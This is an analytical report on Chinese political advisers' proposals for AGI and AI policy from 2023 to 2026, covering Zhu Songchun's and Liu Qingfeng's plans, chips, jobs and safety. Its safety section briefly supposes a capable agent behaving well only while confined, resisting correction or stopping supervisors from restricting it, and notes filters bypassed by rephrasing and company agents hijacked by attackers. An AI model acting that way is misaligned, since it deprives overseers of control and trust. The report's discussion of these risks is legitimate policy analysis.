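Zhu called AGI the strategic high ground of international competition in science and technology for the next ten to twenty years, and compared its influence to that of an "atomic bomb" in information technology. He wanted the state to raise AGI to the level of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era effort that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. The ten to twenty years are the period in which he expected countries to compete over AGI, not a forecast of when it will arrive.

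He expected AGI to disrupt military affairs, industry, social governance and "cognitive confrontation", a term for contests over what an opponent's soldiers and citizens believe. Social governance covers much of what local officials do, from public services to keeping order, and AGI researchers from Beijing were already working on it. According to *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET, one group founded the Peking University-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence in November 2022 to build a "large-scale social simulator", with Wuhan as the test bed. Zhu's own team has a simulator running in the same part of the city, Song Yajuan (2026) reported in *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯* for the news site Guangming Online. It models individuals, organisations and society as a whole, using real city districts and anonymised population data on the scale of a million people. Officials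 can use it to test traffic measures or estimate a policy's effects.

Zhu argued that the matter was urgent and warned that China could fall further behind. He said that many Chinese experts had thought AGI was out of reach six months earlier, but ChatGPT had made the public feel that it was close. He did not say that he shared this feeling. According to the news report, Microsoft had put more than $3 billion into OpenAI by 2022 and planned to add $10 billion, and the United States had spent over $2 billion on AGI research in university laboratories. The report attributes the university figure only to a "credible public document", so it is hard to check.

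He asked the state to plan "clusters" of AGI research, industry and investment funds, all under domestic control and together covering the whole chain. The news report mentions no budget, lead agency or measure of success. A ministry could have responded by paying for a laboratory or a fund, but the country's top leaders would have had to approve anything like the effort of the 1960s.

The proposal clearly dates from 2023, although some copies of the story carry later dates and ChinaTalk's page is undated. Zhu spoke of ChatGPT as recent, and the same ChinaTalk page covers Zhou Hongyi's proposal on large models, which *AI大模型技术攻关需产研协同创新* (Peng, 2023) described in the China Securities Journal on 2 March 2023.

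### The comparison with Two Bombs, One Satellite

In 1955 China's leaders decided to develop an atomic bomb, and the next year they started a missile programme. The Soviet Union helped at first, then withdrew its experts in 1960. From 1962 a special committee under Premier Zhou Enlai coordinated the ministries, armed forces, factories and research institutes. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched its first satellite in 1970. The term "two bombs" usually refers to the nuclear bomb and the guided missile.

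For a Chinese audience, "Two Bombs, One Satellite" recalls a time when China was poor and built what foreign powers would not share. The comparison had obvious appeal in March 2023, five months after the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Zhu's career also resembles that of Qian Xuesen, who returned from the United States in 1955 and led the missile work. Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020, and a BIGAI brochure, *迈向通用人工智能*, describes him as returning home as a "strategic scientist" in AI. Zhang Yunquan, the high-performance computing researcher, has also made the comparison with Two Bombs, One Satellite.

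The comparison makes sense as a request for high priority, but it is much less useful as a guide to organising the research. In 1955 Chinese planners knew that an atomic bomb was possible because three countries had already tested one, and nobody would dispute a successful test. There is no agreed way to determine whether a system is AGI. In early 2024 BIGAI presented Tong Tong, a virtual child that it calls the world's first general agent. A state programme using that description could have claimed its first success within about a year of Zhu's proposal, while most AI researchers elsewhere would have denied that anyone had built AGI.

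The state was also the bomb's only customer. It paid for the work and ran the factories, so nobody had to make a profit. But in 2023, companies with shareholders and products to sell did much of the work on China's large models. Zhou's proposal that month reflected this, since he wanted large technology companies to team up with research institutions, as Microsoft had with OpenAI. A national programme would have had to direct such companies or compete with them for engineers.

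A government that concentrates its money and people on one method could also pick the wrong one. Physicists in the 1950s broadly agreed on how a nuclear bomb worked, but AI researchers disagree about how to reach AGI, and Zhu himself rejects the most popular approach. A government can reduce the risk by funding rival methods, as the American bomb project did with uranium enrichment. Zhu seems open to this. In an interview with Yuan (2025) in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, he said there was more than one path and that innovation should not be confined to any single approach.

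### What Zhu means by AGI

According to Global Times' *China to chart AI exploration path aligned with national reality* (2024), Zhu told reporters at the March 2024 session that he defined general AI as AI that could perform an unlimited number of tasks in ordinary physical and social settings, discover tasks for itself, and act on its own values. The following January he described the ability to discover tasks with a household phrase, "seeing what needs to be done". Someone who notices a spilled drink and wipes it up without being asked has this ability, but a chatbot that waits for instructions does not.

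This differs from the usual definition in Silicon Valley. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A three-year-old could not meet that standard, yet Zhu's model of general intelligence is a child of about that age. The difference also affects how *tongyong rengong zhineng* should be translated. The translator of Yuan's interview chose "general purpose AI", reasoning that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI rather than AI that resembles human cognition. That may be true of most of them, but Zhu does want AI that resembles human cognition, so "AGI" is probably the better translation in his case.

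He also has a formal version of the definition. BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025) reproduces a feature from the journal *Science* that explains it, though BIGAI and Peking University's AI institute supported the feature, so it is not independent reporting. Zhu describes an agent as a point in a mathematical space with three components, (C, U, V):

- C is the cognitive architecture, the process by which the agent reasons, learns and decides.
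- U is a set of "potential functions" that represent how well the agent can understand its surroundings and act in them.
- V is a set of "value functions", arranged in a hierarchy, that give the agent its motives.

The feature uses the example of an agent that finds a baby crying on the floor. U would cover whether the agent recognises the baby's distress and can help. V would determine how much it cares about helping compared with whatever else it was doing, and C would turn these into a decision. The scheme lets researchers describe very different agents in the same terms, but it does not by itself specify which points in the space count as general intelligence.

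BIGAI modelled its Tong Test on developmental tests for infants, and the test assesses both abilities and values. Tong Tong, the virtual girl, looks three or four years old and lives in a simulated world with objects and other people. (*Tong* is the first character of *tongyong*, "general".) Zhu said in 2024 that she had the complete neural and value system of a child of that age. He mentioned pouring tea and keeping someone company as future uses, but these would not be enough to prove such a strong claim.

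By July 2026 Tong Tong was in its third generation. Song reports that it had come first overall in an "authoritative" evaluation and had beaten GPT-5 and other leading foreign models on six subtasks. Song does not name the evaluation. If it was the Tong Test, BIGAI's own theory shaped both the agent and the test. GPT-5 was also almost a year old by then, so the result is of little use for comparing Zhu's approach with the best language models.

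### Why he distrusts larger language models

Leading AI companies have improved language models largely by training them on more data with more computing power, a method researchers call scaling. Zhu thinks scaling leads to imitation. In the *Science* feature, he compares today's models to parrots, which can repeat many words, and AGI to a crow, which can pursue its own goals in the physical world. He told his 2026 audience that language models fit patterns in text and have no motives, so they can never answer why they should do something.

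His alternative is "small data, big tasks", in which an agent would start with a cognitive architecture and a system of values, and learn a wide range of tasks from relatively few examples, much as a child does. According to the feature, Zhu built the first large annotated image dataset at the Lotus Hill Institute in 2005, before he concluded that data and particular learning models were not enough.

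Scaling has done better since 2023 than this argument implies. Companies now build language-model agents that can work through long tasks with little supervision. Zhu could reply that a person still chooses the goal, which is an important difference under his definition, but a ministry that wants useful machines may not care much about that difference.

The feature presents the success of the Hangzhou company DeepSeek as good news for Zhu, because its chatbot seemed to rival ChatGPT at a reported training cost below $6 million. That success supports his claim that people overrate computing power, but not his claim that language models are the wrong kind of system, since DeepSeek's model is also a large language model.

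In the January 2025 interview, Zhu described competition over AI as a struggle to control the narrative. He argued that Americans present data, computing power and chips as barriers that other countries cannot overcome, so investors send their money to the United States, companies elsewhere become cautious, and the gap widens. He quoted a military maxim of Mao's, which the translator renders as "you do you, and I'll do me", to argue that China should stop reacting to foreign ideas.

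The feature traces Zhu's view to an article he published in 2017, three years before he founded BIGAI and five years before the American chip restrictions. A method that needs fewer chips would suit both China and BIGAI, which already works that way, but that does not seem to be why he adopted the view.

Zhu was therefore using ChatGPT's fame and Microsoft's spending to argue for a different kind of research from OpenAI's. The March 2023 news report does not discuss technical methods, so this reading depends on his earlier and later statements, which are consistent. ChinaTalk's editor added a comment to the translation that AI racing would continue as long as China and the United States were in strategic competition. Zhu's language of high ground and aces fits a race, but he was asking China to compete by a different technical approach.

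### His statements from 2024 to 2026

At the March 2024 session, Zhu spoke at the "Members' Corridor", an official press event for CPPCC members. CGTN (2024) reported that he now called AGI a typical example of "new quality productive forces", Xi Jinping's slogan for growth based on advanced technology. He still described AGI as a key area of global competition, but in these reports he talked about housework, care of the elderly and companionship, and did not mention weapons. He may have dropped the previous year's language only because he was speaking at an official press event.

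He also said that talent would decide the competition. *What CPPCC members say* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) quotes him calling it "of crucial importance" to cultivate talent. His own training work began in 2021, when he took charge of new AGI classes at Peking University and Tsinghua University, according to Peking University's *最强联合PLUS！北大清华通用人工智能实验班开启！*. Eight more universities joined a training programme with BIGAI in 2023.

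In March 2025, Zhu was planning a proposal on support for AI specialists, according to the Xinhua report *AI in spotlight at China's "two sessions"* (Yao, Zhao and Huang, 2025). He said universities had rushed to open AI institutes but were struggling to recruit deans and enough qualified staff. This request was far smaller than his 2023 one and much easier for a ministry to grant. He may have given up on a national programme or decided that trained people had to come first.

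Zhu does not appear to have publicised a proposal at the March 2026 session, though he may have filed one. In July he spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, his first appearance there since 2019. In *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*, an article for Tencent Tech, Xiaojing (2026) interpreted his absence as a kind of statement, because large models and scaling had dominated the conference in those years. Zhu was still complaining that Chinese researchers followed foreign fashions. "America proposes concepts, we explain concepts," he said in the talk, according to Song.

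By October he was hosting a *People's Daily* programme on AI+. People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) identifies him as a CPPCC member and describes the three cases he presented: an assistant that answers residents' requests in Chongqing, a model that adjusts equipment at an asphalt factory in Shandong, and a weather-warning system that China offers to developing countries. The factory's operators now make over 80 percent fewer manual adjustments in the control room. The factory model does a job that engineers defined in advance, so it is not AGI by Zhu's own definition. He was explaining government policy to the public, as the CPPCC expects its members to do, and the article contains no call for a national AGI programme.

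### What his institute stood to gain

Zhu directed BIGAI and held senior AI posts at Peking University, so he could have supplied a national programme with a laboratory, staff and students. A state that adopted his definition of AGI might also have adopted the Tong Test as a standard, which would have given BIGAI influence over how other laboratories measured their progress.

According to the institute's brochure, it set up a national key laboratory for AGI with Peking University in 2023, with Zhu as director, and the training programme with other universities started that year with the Ministry of Education's support. In 2024 the Beijing city government's work report mentioned Tong Tong. None of this shows that the proposal had an effect, because the institute already had strong official connections and the laboratory could well have been under discussion before March 2023.

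BIGAI has also built something like the clusters Zhu asked for, on a smaller scale. Song describes a network in which Beijing does the basic research, the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River turn it into products, and Wuhan, Xi'an and the Chengdu-Chongqing area develop their own specialities. BIGAI also leads an alliance with seven large companies to write Chinese standards for AI in robots. A national programme could have funded much of this work.

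### Values and safety

The news report on the 2023 proposal mentions no safety measures. In March 2024, Zhu said he wanted AGI to develop safely along a path suited to China.

His fullest comments come from a panel at SafeAI, a 2023 conference, with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about losing control of advanced AI. According to the *Science* feature, Russell asked how people could keep AGI agents in check. Zhu answered that developers could start with tight limits on an agent's abilities and values and relax them gradually as the agent proved safe and controllable. As a comparison, he said that engineers first kept robots in cages, and now self-driving cars operate on certain roads. He added that an explicit cognitive architecture would help, since people can control a system better if they understand how it works.

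Gradual release is sensible, but it depends on tests that show how an agent will behave once it has more freedom. A capable agent might behave well because it is in the cage. Engineers can put a car back on a test track, but an agent that plans better than its supervisors might be able to stop them from restricting it again.

The more basic disagreement is about motives. Zhu thinks that a real AGI must generate its own goals, but many safety researchers regard this as the dangerous part, because such goals may give a machine reasons to resist correction. Zhu answers that good values can make an autonomous agent safe, and that developers should build them in explicitly. The feature suggests that agents able to model other minds might follow the golden rule. But an agent could understand what people want without caring about it, as swindlers do. Zhu's approach would have an advantage if researchers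 could read an agent's values directly from V, but they would still have to specify the right values, and nobody has shown that this works for an agent of human-level ability.

In 2026 Zhu was more dismissive of warnings about AI. He told the Shanghai conference that people were exaggerating the threat to attract capital, which he called "Oppenheimer-style marketing", after the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Three years earlier, Zhu had himself compared AGI to the atomic bomb to persuade the state to invest in it. His comparison concerned AGI's strategic importance and not the danger of losing control, so he did not strictly contradict himself.

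## Liu Qingfeng's AGI plan and the proposals to catch up with the United States

Unlike Zhu, who wanted China to take a different route to AGI, Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek wanted it to follow OpenAI's route and catch up by building equally good language models on Chinese hardware. In March 2024 he asked the state for a national AGI development plan.

### Liu's requests before and after ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, Liu mostly asked the state to use AI products. In March 2022 he submitted eight suggestions on AI in education, health care and elderly care, according to China Daily's *Two sessions* (2022). In one, he wanted schools to adopt more of the new teaching devices, which he thought would support a government policy of reducing homework and private tutoring.

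A year later he asked for help to build large models. Chinese companies and institutes had released several by then, but he said a significant gap remained between them and ChatGPT, according to China Daily's *NPC deputy calls for more efforts toward China's large language models* (2023). He said closing the gap would take large and continuing investment, and he wanted leading companies to head the research, with universities as partners.

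Liu's 2023 requests, as translated by ChinaTalk, included a public computing platform where research institutes and start-ups could train models, and a national data platform with rules for contributing and sharing data lawfully. He also wanted investment funds to try agreements like Microsoft's with OpenAI, which he thought suited the long-term aims of founders and key engineers.

Liu wanted all of this to run on Chinese storage, processors and operating systems, because he believed that China could not otherwise control the future of its own models. The US government had already put his company, iFlytek, on a trade blacklist in October 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, three years before it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China as a whole. iFlytek launched its own large model, Spark, in May 2023.

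### The AGI development plan of 2024

China's State Council had already issued a national AI plan in 2017. Liu credited it with giving the country technical reserves and research teams, according to China Daily's *Deputy calls for national plan for AGI development in the country* (2024). But he said that generative AI had since made competition fiercer and that China lagged the United States in key respects, so a new plan should address those weaknesses.

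Global Times' *China ought to formulate AGI development plan* (2024), which drew on a document from iFlytek, calls the request a "motion" and counts nine measures. It was probably a suggestion in the NPC's terms, since Liu was asking for a government plan and not a law. The fullest account, in China Trade News (2024), numbers five measures and lists four more briefly:

1. **Funding.** The state would support research on general-purpose models for five years, through special projects on computing power, data and algorithms. Local governments could issue bonds to build computing centres. State-owned companies would give priority to Chinese models, and sensitive or strategic fields could use only models under Chinese control. A separate programme would support multilingual models for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme.
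2. **A domestic industry around the models.** This meant opening Chinese models to developers, building open-source communities, and using the models in factories, software, cars, appliances and robots.
3. **Training data.** A national platform would collect public records, electronic books, audio, video and industry data. National laboratories and leading companies would compete for projects that gave them early, cheap access.
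4. **Evaluation.** National bodies and leading companies would publish trusted tests, so that buyers did not have to rely on commercial rankings or on scores that developers had gamed.
5. **Basic research.** Topics included how new abilities emerge in large models, trustworthy training, reinforcement learning, brain science, quantum computing and the use of AI in other sciences.
6. **Schools.** Large models would support teaching at every level, and the state would find new ways to train the most talented AI students.
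7. **Skills.** Researchers would study what abilities people need in an age of AGI, and colleges would train more people to apply it.
8. **Law.** The state would speed up the drafting and review of laws and regulations on AGI.
9. **Ethics.** The state would fund research on AGI's ethical and human implications.

Liu's request for ethics research was small. He used the term *ruan keti*, which refers to studies in policy or the humanities, and these cost little compared with training a model. China Trade News does not report which questions he wanted researchers to answer. The "trustworthy training" in the fifth measure might include some technical safety work.

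Several of the other measures would have helped iFlytek directly. It sells a Chinese model to state-owned companies, it could expect to be among the "leading companies" with cheap data, and it might have helped write the tests for its own product. The company told Global Times that since October 2023 it had been working with major firms in 12 industries on specialised models.

In the interview that Yu translates, Liu called Spark the first Chinese language model trained entirely on domestic computing power and estimated that it could match GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, within six months. He thought the release of GPT-5 might widen the gap again to more than a year, but that China could reach a comparable level in one to two years if it organised its computing power, data and model training well.

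This forecast was convenient for someone asking for state money, since it implied that China needed help to close the gap and that help would work. Others in the industry were gloomier. Zeng Yi, a CPPCC member who heads the state-owned China Electronics Corporation, warned that the gap could widen unless China took decisive measures (Lo and Zhang, *‘Two sessions’ 2024*, 2024). "We are all very anxious," he said (South China Morning Post, *‘Two sessions’ 2024*, 2024).

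### What Liu means by AGI

Liu and Zhu both use the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* but mean different things by it. Zhu wants an agent that finds its own tasks. Liu measures progress by whether a Chinese model performs as well as GPT-4 or its successors, which a model could do without getting any closer to what Zhu wants.

China Daily's article on the 2024 plan explains AGI as the ability to do many tasks, such as writing essays, finding bugs in programs and making business plans, all of which ChatGPT could already do. China Trade News reports Liu speaking of an AGI "industry" in China and abroad, with products and customers, which also fits existing systems better than a future machine. "General-purpose AI development plan" would therefore be a reasonable translation of what he asked for. Yu gives a stronger reading, describing Liu as an exception among the 2024 proposers because he saw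 global competition as a race to develop AGI.

The two men also disagree about where progress comes from. In an October 2026 interview with the newspaper National Business Daily, Liu said the past year had brought no great breakthrough in how developers train large models (Li Shaoting, 2026, *暂不必担忧模型的失控，更迫切的问题就在眼前*). He said the models had simply become larger and had more good data. If that is right, a country can catch up by concentrating chips and data, as Liu proposed. Zhu's programme depends on there being a limit to what larger models and more data can achieve.

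It is easier to check whether a Chinese model matches the best American one than whether it meets Zhu's definition, but the target changes with each OpenAI release. Liu's plan set no point at which China would have finished building AGI.

### Chips and state buyers in 2025

At the March 2025 session, Liu concentrated on hardware. *LLMs using domestic chips need of hour* (Ma, 2025) reported that Liu wanted special financial support for companies that develop Chinese AI chips and for those that train language models on them. He also wanted state-owned enterprises to give priority to models developed on such chips.

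He argued that an AI industry without domestic chips was "building a skyscraper on someone else's foundation". Liu said China also lacked much of the software used with them, such as open-source training frameworks and development platforms. Engineers have spent years writing AI software for the chips of the American company Nvidia, so a developer who switches to another maker's chips has to rebuild or adapt many tools.

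He added that every publicly downloadable large language model except Spark had been trained on Nvidia chips. If he was right, a purchasing rule favouring models developed on Chinese chips would have given his company an advantage over nearly all its rivals. The claim is doubtful, because China Telecom released a model called TeleChat2 in September 2024 and said it was also trained on domestic computing power. Still, Liu's company had unusual experience of the problems he described, and a competitor that trained on Nvidia chips would have had less reason to raise them.

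### Jobs and public services in 2025 and 2026

Liu also began to ask for protection against AI's effects on employment. Before the 2025 session he proposed a trial of AI-unemployment insurance, led by the government and run by insurers, according to Sun in *As AI disrupts China jobs, could a dedicated insurance fund protect workers?*. He wanted a fund for the most vulnerable jobs, an early-warning system in the main manufacturing regions, and free training for people on low incomes. Companies that used AI on a large scale would have to report how many jobs it displaced and how they planned to re-employ the workers. This reporting requirement could have burdened iFlytek's customers, so his company's interest does not explain it well.

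In March 2026 he told the China Securities Journal (2026) that the state should include AI in basic public health care, set entry standards for AI health assistants, and start a national project on AI and rare diseases. He wanted schools to teach AI to all pupils, and vocational colleges to teach people to work alongside it. He also asked for simpler rules, suitable taxes and subsidised computing for "one-person companies", whose founders use AI for work that once needed employees.

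iFlytek had a stake in the health requests, since its medical assistant was in use in more than 800 counties and districts by that autumn, according to a People's Daily article on Liu's views. The assistant gives doctors diagnostic suggestions and risk warnings, and the doctors make the final decisions.

The newspaper's list does not include a new call for an AGI plan. Liu later told Li that his "No. 1 suggestion" of 2026 was a social safety net. He estimated that within five years, or ten at most, 10 to 20 percent of people might be able to produce everything society needs. He wondered whether a three-day week or a four-hour day could spread the remaining work, and whether people might one day earn wages for exercising or singing well.

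He gave no basis for these numbers in the interview. Such an economy would need machines close to AGI as OpenAI defines it, so the estimate is bolder than anything in his 2024 plan. Yet he thought unemployment was more urgent than loss of control. He believed that AI had no real self-awareness and that there was no present reason to fear a complete loss of control, though he did not rule one out in the future.

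### Partnerships and pooled computing power

Other proposers agreed with Liu that China had to catch up but had different ideas about who should build the models. In 2023, Zhou Hongyi proposed a Chinese "Microsoft + OpenAI", in which a large technology company would provide money and computing power and a research institution would do the research. He also proposed several national open-source projects so that many outside developers could help improve the models. These projects would have given smaller companies access to a model that none of them could afford to train.

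Kou Gang, a CPPCC member who teaches at Southwestern University of Finance and Economics, made the most detailed request about computing power that year. He thought the country had plenty of computing centres but used them badly. Some were overloaded while others stood idle, and operators could not shift work between provinces as demand changed. Supercomputing centres had different front-end systems and rules, and small companies and research groups often could not afford time on them. Kou wanted dedicated lines to connect the centres, one login for all of them, and pay-as-you-go prices.

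He also asked the science and industry ministries for an emergency research programme on large models, and for money to build good datasets. He said that foreign companies owned most of the underlying software and hardware, and that many foreign datasets were closed to users in China. Liu's data platform would also have addressed the shortage of datasets. In 2024 Zhou Yuan, founder of the question-and-answer site Zhihu, said that less than 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's training data was Chinese. He wanted common standards for labelling data and more access to government records.

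In 2024 Zhang Yunquan proposed something closer to a national programme. He called for a "sovereign" large model, which a country builds with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. He took the term from Nvidia. China had over a hundred competing models, and Zhang complained that they spread its limited computing power too thin. Some companies built on foreign open-source models and duplicated one another's work. He wanted the state to form teams and concentrate resources on one effort, because a country without its own model might face sanctions.

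Zhang did not think existing state policy would provide the computing power. The government was already moving data processing from the crowded east of China to the west under its "East Data, West Computing" policy. He said the policy would not help train language models, because it mainly served ordinary data centres and cloud computing.

A technical constraint supports his objection. Thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange results, so they work best close together, with very fast connections. A network like Kou's can send separate jobs to idle centres in different provinces, which would help start-ups and university groups, but it would be much less useful for combining those centres to train a single model as large as GPT-4. Zhang's plan needed large clusters in a few places, and it would have left less computing power for everyone else.

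Choosing one national model would also have ended much of the competition that Zhang considered wasteful. Liu, Kou and Zhou all left more room for companies to try different methods. DeepSeek's later success showed why that could be valuable, since a committee choosing a national champion in March 2024 might well have passed over DeepSeek, a small laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund.

CPPCC members continued to call for better use of computing power in 2026. Lian Yuming, a member who heads an urban development institute, wanted to adjust the east-west policy and classify computing resources, according to China Daily's *Call to optimize computing power network* (2026). The leadership made a national computing network a priority in April, but the state broadcaster CCTV (2026) reported in July that computing power was still in short supply, expensive and often in the wrong region. Zhang's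 public comments had moved to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. He wanted standard protocols to make agents easier to understand and control, according to HK01's *兩會2026｜AI相關產業規模將超10萬億元 創造新崗位賦能傳統* (2026).

### The case for applications first

Most proposers in 2024 did not share Liu's priorities. Yu found that only a handful mentioned AGI research, and that most saw AGI as a distant goal with little connection to China's economic situation. They thought China's advantage lay in applications.

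Zhou was one of them. A year after calling for a Chinese "Microsoft + OpenAI", he said that China needed more time to catch up in general-purpose models but could already compete in specialised applications. He wanted the government and state-owned companies to offer developers narrow tasks that a model could do thoroughly. Companies would first organise their own knowledge, then use it to customise a model.

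Qian Feng, an engineer and CPPCC member, saw the difficulty as applying AI in factories. He called AI "merely a tool and means" and wanted developers to start from what manufacturers needed. A better general model does not help a factory much if nobody has connected it to the machines or collected the right data.

By 2026 Zhou had extended the argument to chips. Developers use training compute to build a model and inference compute to run it. He thought training compute had limited room for growth and inference compute had unlimited room, since an agent uses inference compute every time it works. He therefore argued that China should do more than chase Nvidia's high-end training chips (United Daily News, 2026). Many companies want to run models on their own premises but cannot afford Nvidia's B200, and cheaper inference chips would be enough for them.

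His proposal that year called for national guidance on where to build inference clusters, with fast ones near major industrial areas, according to Lv and Zhu's *Chinese Tech Execs Propose Policies to Promote AI Use, Inference Computing Power*. China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026) reported that he also wanted public platforms on which small companies could build agents cheaply. According to etnet (2026), Zhou believed AI had moved from competition between models to large-scale use of agents. As in 2024, he also wanted a role for companies that combine AI with security, as 360 does.

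Deng Zhonghan, a chip engineer and CPPCC member, told the China Securities Journal that Western AI mostly served the "virtual economy", while China had a huge manufacturing workforce and needed AI for the real economy. He also doubted that present methods were good enough for critical tasks. He said that models choose the most probable answer without understanding physical laws, and that large clusters use enormous amounts of electricity. His team was developing a processor that it hoped would reduce both problems.

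Liu's main subject in 2022 had been applications. He did not oppose them in 2024, but argued that they depend on the quality of the underlying general model. He cited OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3, speech recogniser Whisper and video generator Sora as successes built on GPT-4. Whisper is a poor example, since OpenAI released it six months before GPT-4. His argument is stronger for agents, because a model that reasons badly will make mistakes in almost any job.

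The dispute is about whether Chinese companies can rely on having a good general model to build on. In 2024 many of them used open-source models from foreign companies, which could stop releasing them. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025 they could get a strong Chinese model for free, which weakened the case for a state-led model. Chinese developers still depended on Nvidia chips to train new models, which may be why Liu's requests that year were mostly about hardware.

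### Wang Jian's objection to the race

Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business and now directs Zhejiang Lab, objected to the comparison with the United States. He said in March 2026 that what mattered was which country could contribute more to the world through AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry* (2026). He thought China could contribute the most because its companies let others download their models.

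Wang preferred the term "open weights" to "open source". A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run or adapt the model. He argued that programmers who publish code mainly give away their own ideas and effort, while a company that publishes weights also gives away the results of the computing power and electricity it paid for. Poorer countries could then use models they could not afford to train.

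This is a good reason to value open models, but it does not remove the rivalry. A company can win users from American competitors by giving away its model weights, as Alibaba, Wang's former employer, gives away its own. The 2026 Government Work Report described Chinese models as ahead in the global open-source ecosystem, according to FINET (2026). Officials and experts were also saying that AI should not be a zero-sum game, according to 鉅亨網's *2026中國兩會* (2026), so Wang stayed close to the official line. Gao Wen, an NPC deputy who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, described AI at the same session as a competition between great powers.

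### How Liu's forecast turned out

Liu's first estimate was that Spark, his own product, would match GPT-4 by about September 2024. A company's benchmark scores would not prove that it had, as Liu had implied when he complained about developers gaming the tests.

By the second estimate, China would have models comparable with the best American ones between March 2025 and March 2026. DeepSeek came close in January 2025, slightly before that period. But DeepSeek was a private company and, by Liu's own account, had trained its model on Nvidia chips, so the gap had narrowed without the national plan or the domestic hardware he had called for.

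China had not permanently closed the gap with the United States by the end of the period. Gao said in March 2026 that the United States was still stronger in base models and theory, while China did better in applications and engineering. That October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, and Liu told Li that people had probably not expected AI to progress so fast.

ITHome (2026) reported that in the same week Liu told his company's developer conference that Chinese computing power was about two generations behind the world's best. He also said that hardly any companies in the domestic ecosystem were putting real effort into training large models. iFlytek launched Spark X2.6 at the conference. 澎湃新闻's *科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6及系列产品，推动全国产AI迈向规模化应用* (2026) presented the model as part of a move towards large-scale use of all-Chinese AI.

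A gap of two generations in computing power need not produce an equally large gap between models, because a developer can partly make up for slower chips by using more of them and better software, though this takes more electricity. CCTV reported that China's first cluster of 100,000 domestic AI processors opened in July 2026, which should make this approach easier. In his People's Daily article, Liu claims that Chinese companies can now train and run large models entirely on domestic hardware, but acknowledges that they still need to improve training efficiency and reduce running costs.

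Liu could fairly reply that his forecast depended on the state pooling resources, and that DeepSeek's success did not test this. At the October conference he predicted, this time without dates, that Chinese computing power would soon be one generation behind, then half a generation, and would eventually catch up or even lead.

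## Proposals on AI safety and security

Zhou Hongyi, who asked in 2023 for a Chinese "Microsoft + OpenAI", and Qi Xiangdong have both spoken about the dangers of AI at every session since 2024. They founded 360 together in 2005, and Qi started Qi-Anxin in 2014. Most of their requests concern attacks, leaks and fraud. Each has also warned, much more briefly, that people might lose control of very capable AI.

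### Zhou's standards for large models

In 2024 Zhou divided the risks into technical security, content security and human security, by which he meant people's ability to control a much stronger AI. He wanted developers to build security into their models and the state to write standards for testing them.

Many developers protect a model with a separate filter that checks users' requests and the model's answers and blocks anything it detects as dangerous. Users can often get past a filter by rephrasing the request, and the filter does not change what the model has learned. According to Yu, Zhou told reporters that such external add-ons were no longer viable. Building security into the model would mean choosing training data carefully, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and deciding before release which files and tools it can access. The developer has to do most of this work, so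 the idea does not obviously favour outside security companies, though Zhou also wanted the state to work with companies like his own.

National standards would give regulators and buyers a common set of tests, which they could use to reject models that failed. China Daily's *CPPCC member urges focus on AI security* (2024) reports that Zhou wanted the evaluations to prevent people from misusing or exploiting models. His examples were fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or speech) and the sabotage of a country's political and security systems. Checking whether people could control a model would take different tests, such as whether an agent obeys an order to stop, and the coverage of Zhou's proposal mentions none. He had named human security as one of three kinds of risk but offered no specific remedy for it.

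Zhou's request for standards was also partly out of date when he made it. According to Qi-Anxin's company magazine (2024), by the session's first week a standards committee had issued the basic security requirements for generative AI, which included instructions for assessing models. Zhou may have wanted stricter or broader standards, but the press reports do not explain how his would differ.

He presented safety as part of competition with the United States. He told China Daily that the US Department of Defense was working more closely with OpenAI, and that AI mattered to "the country's fate". According to a post on 360's own forum, he also argued that week that China should attend to model safety early to avoid restrictions in future international competition. He did not explain who would impose them. On this view, a country makes its models safe so that it can keep developing and selling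 them, and has no reason to slow down.

Safety was only one of his subjects that year. China Daily's *Biz leaders offer thoughts on China's future at two sessions* (2024) lists his proposals on public infrastructure for digital security, fitting large models to particular industries, and industrial development. By August he was concentrating on attackers, telling China Daily (2024) that criminals could use AI to write attack software and build phishing websites, which trick people into handing over passwords, and that defenders would need AI to keep up.

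### Hallucinations and models that guard models

Zhou's best-known request of 2025 was for regulators to be more lenient. Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which engineers call hallucination. Zhou thought developers could not eliminate it and should not want to, because the ability that produces false statements also lets a model connect distant ideas. He told the Chinese edition of Global Times that hallucination was extremely important for achieving AGI and that scientific research could never do without it.

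This view has some merit. A chemist looking for a new drug wants a model to suggest molecules that nobody has tried, even though most of the suggestions will be wrong. But the chemist also needs to know which statements are guesses. Presenting a guess as established fact is a separate fault, and developers can work on it without making the model less inventive.

Zhou proposed a legal "safe harbour" for companies whose models make ordinary mistakes. He took the idea from internet regulation, where a safe harbour protects a website from liability for what its users upload, as long as it removes unlawful material when someone reports it. Under his proposal, regulators would give AI companies a chance to correct such mistakes instead of immediately shutting down their products or removing them from sale. He hoped this would help more companies repeat DeepSeek's success.

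The comparison is imperfect because a website's users create what they upload, whereas a company's own model produces the false statement. A developer also cannot delete a hallucination as a website deletes a video, because the model writes a new answer each time, so the developer can only make errors less common. Zhou suggested retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant passages in a trusted source and the model answers from them. This helps, though a model can still misread the passages.

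He accepted that hallucinations were a very serious problem in medicine, law and finance. He was also worried about the knowledge bases and agents in the systems that companies were installing. A knowledge base holds the internal documents that a company's model consults, and an employee without permission to open a document might get its contents by asking the model. An agent can act through the company's email and control systems, so an attacker who takes it over could send harmful messages or stop a production line.

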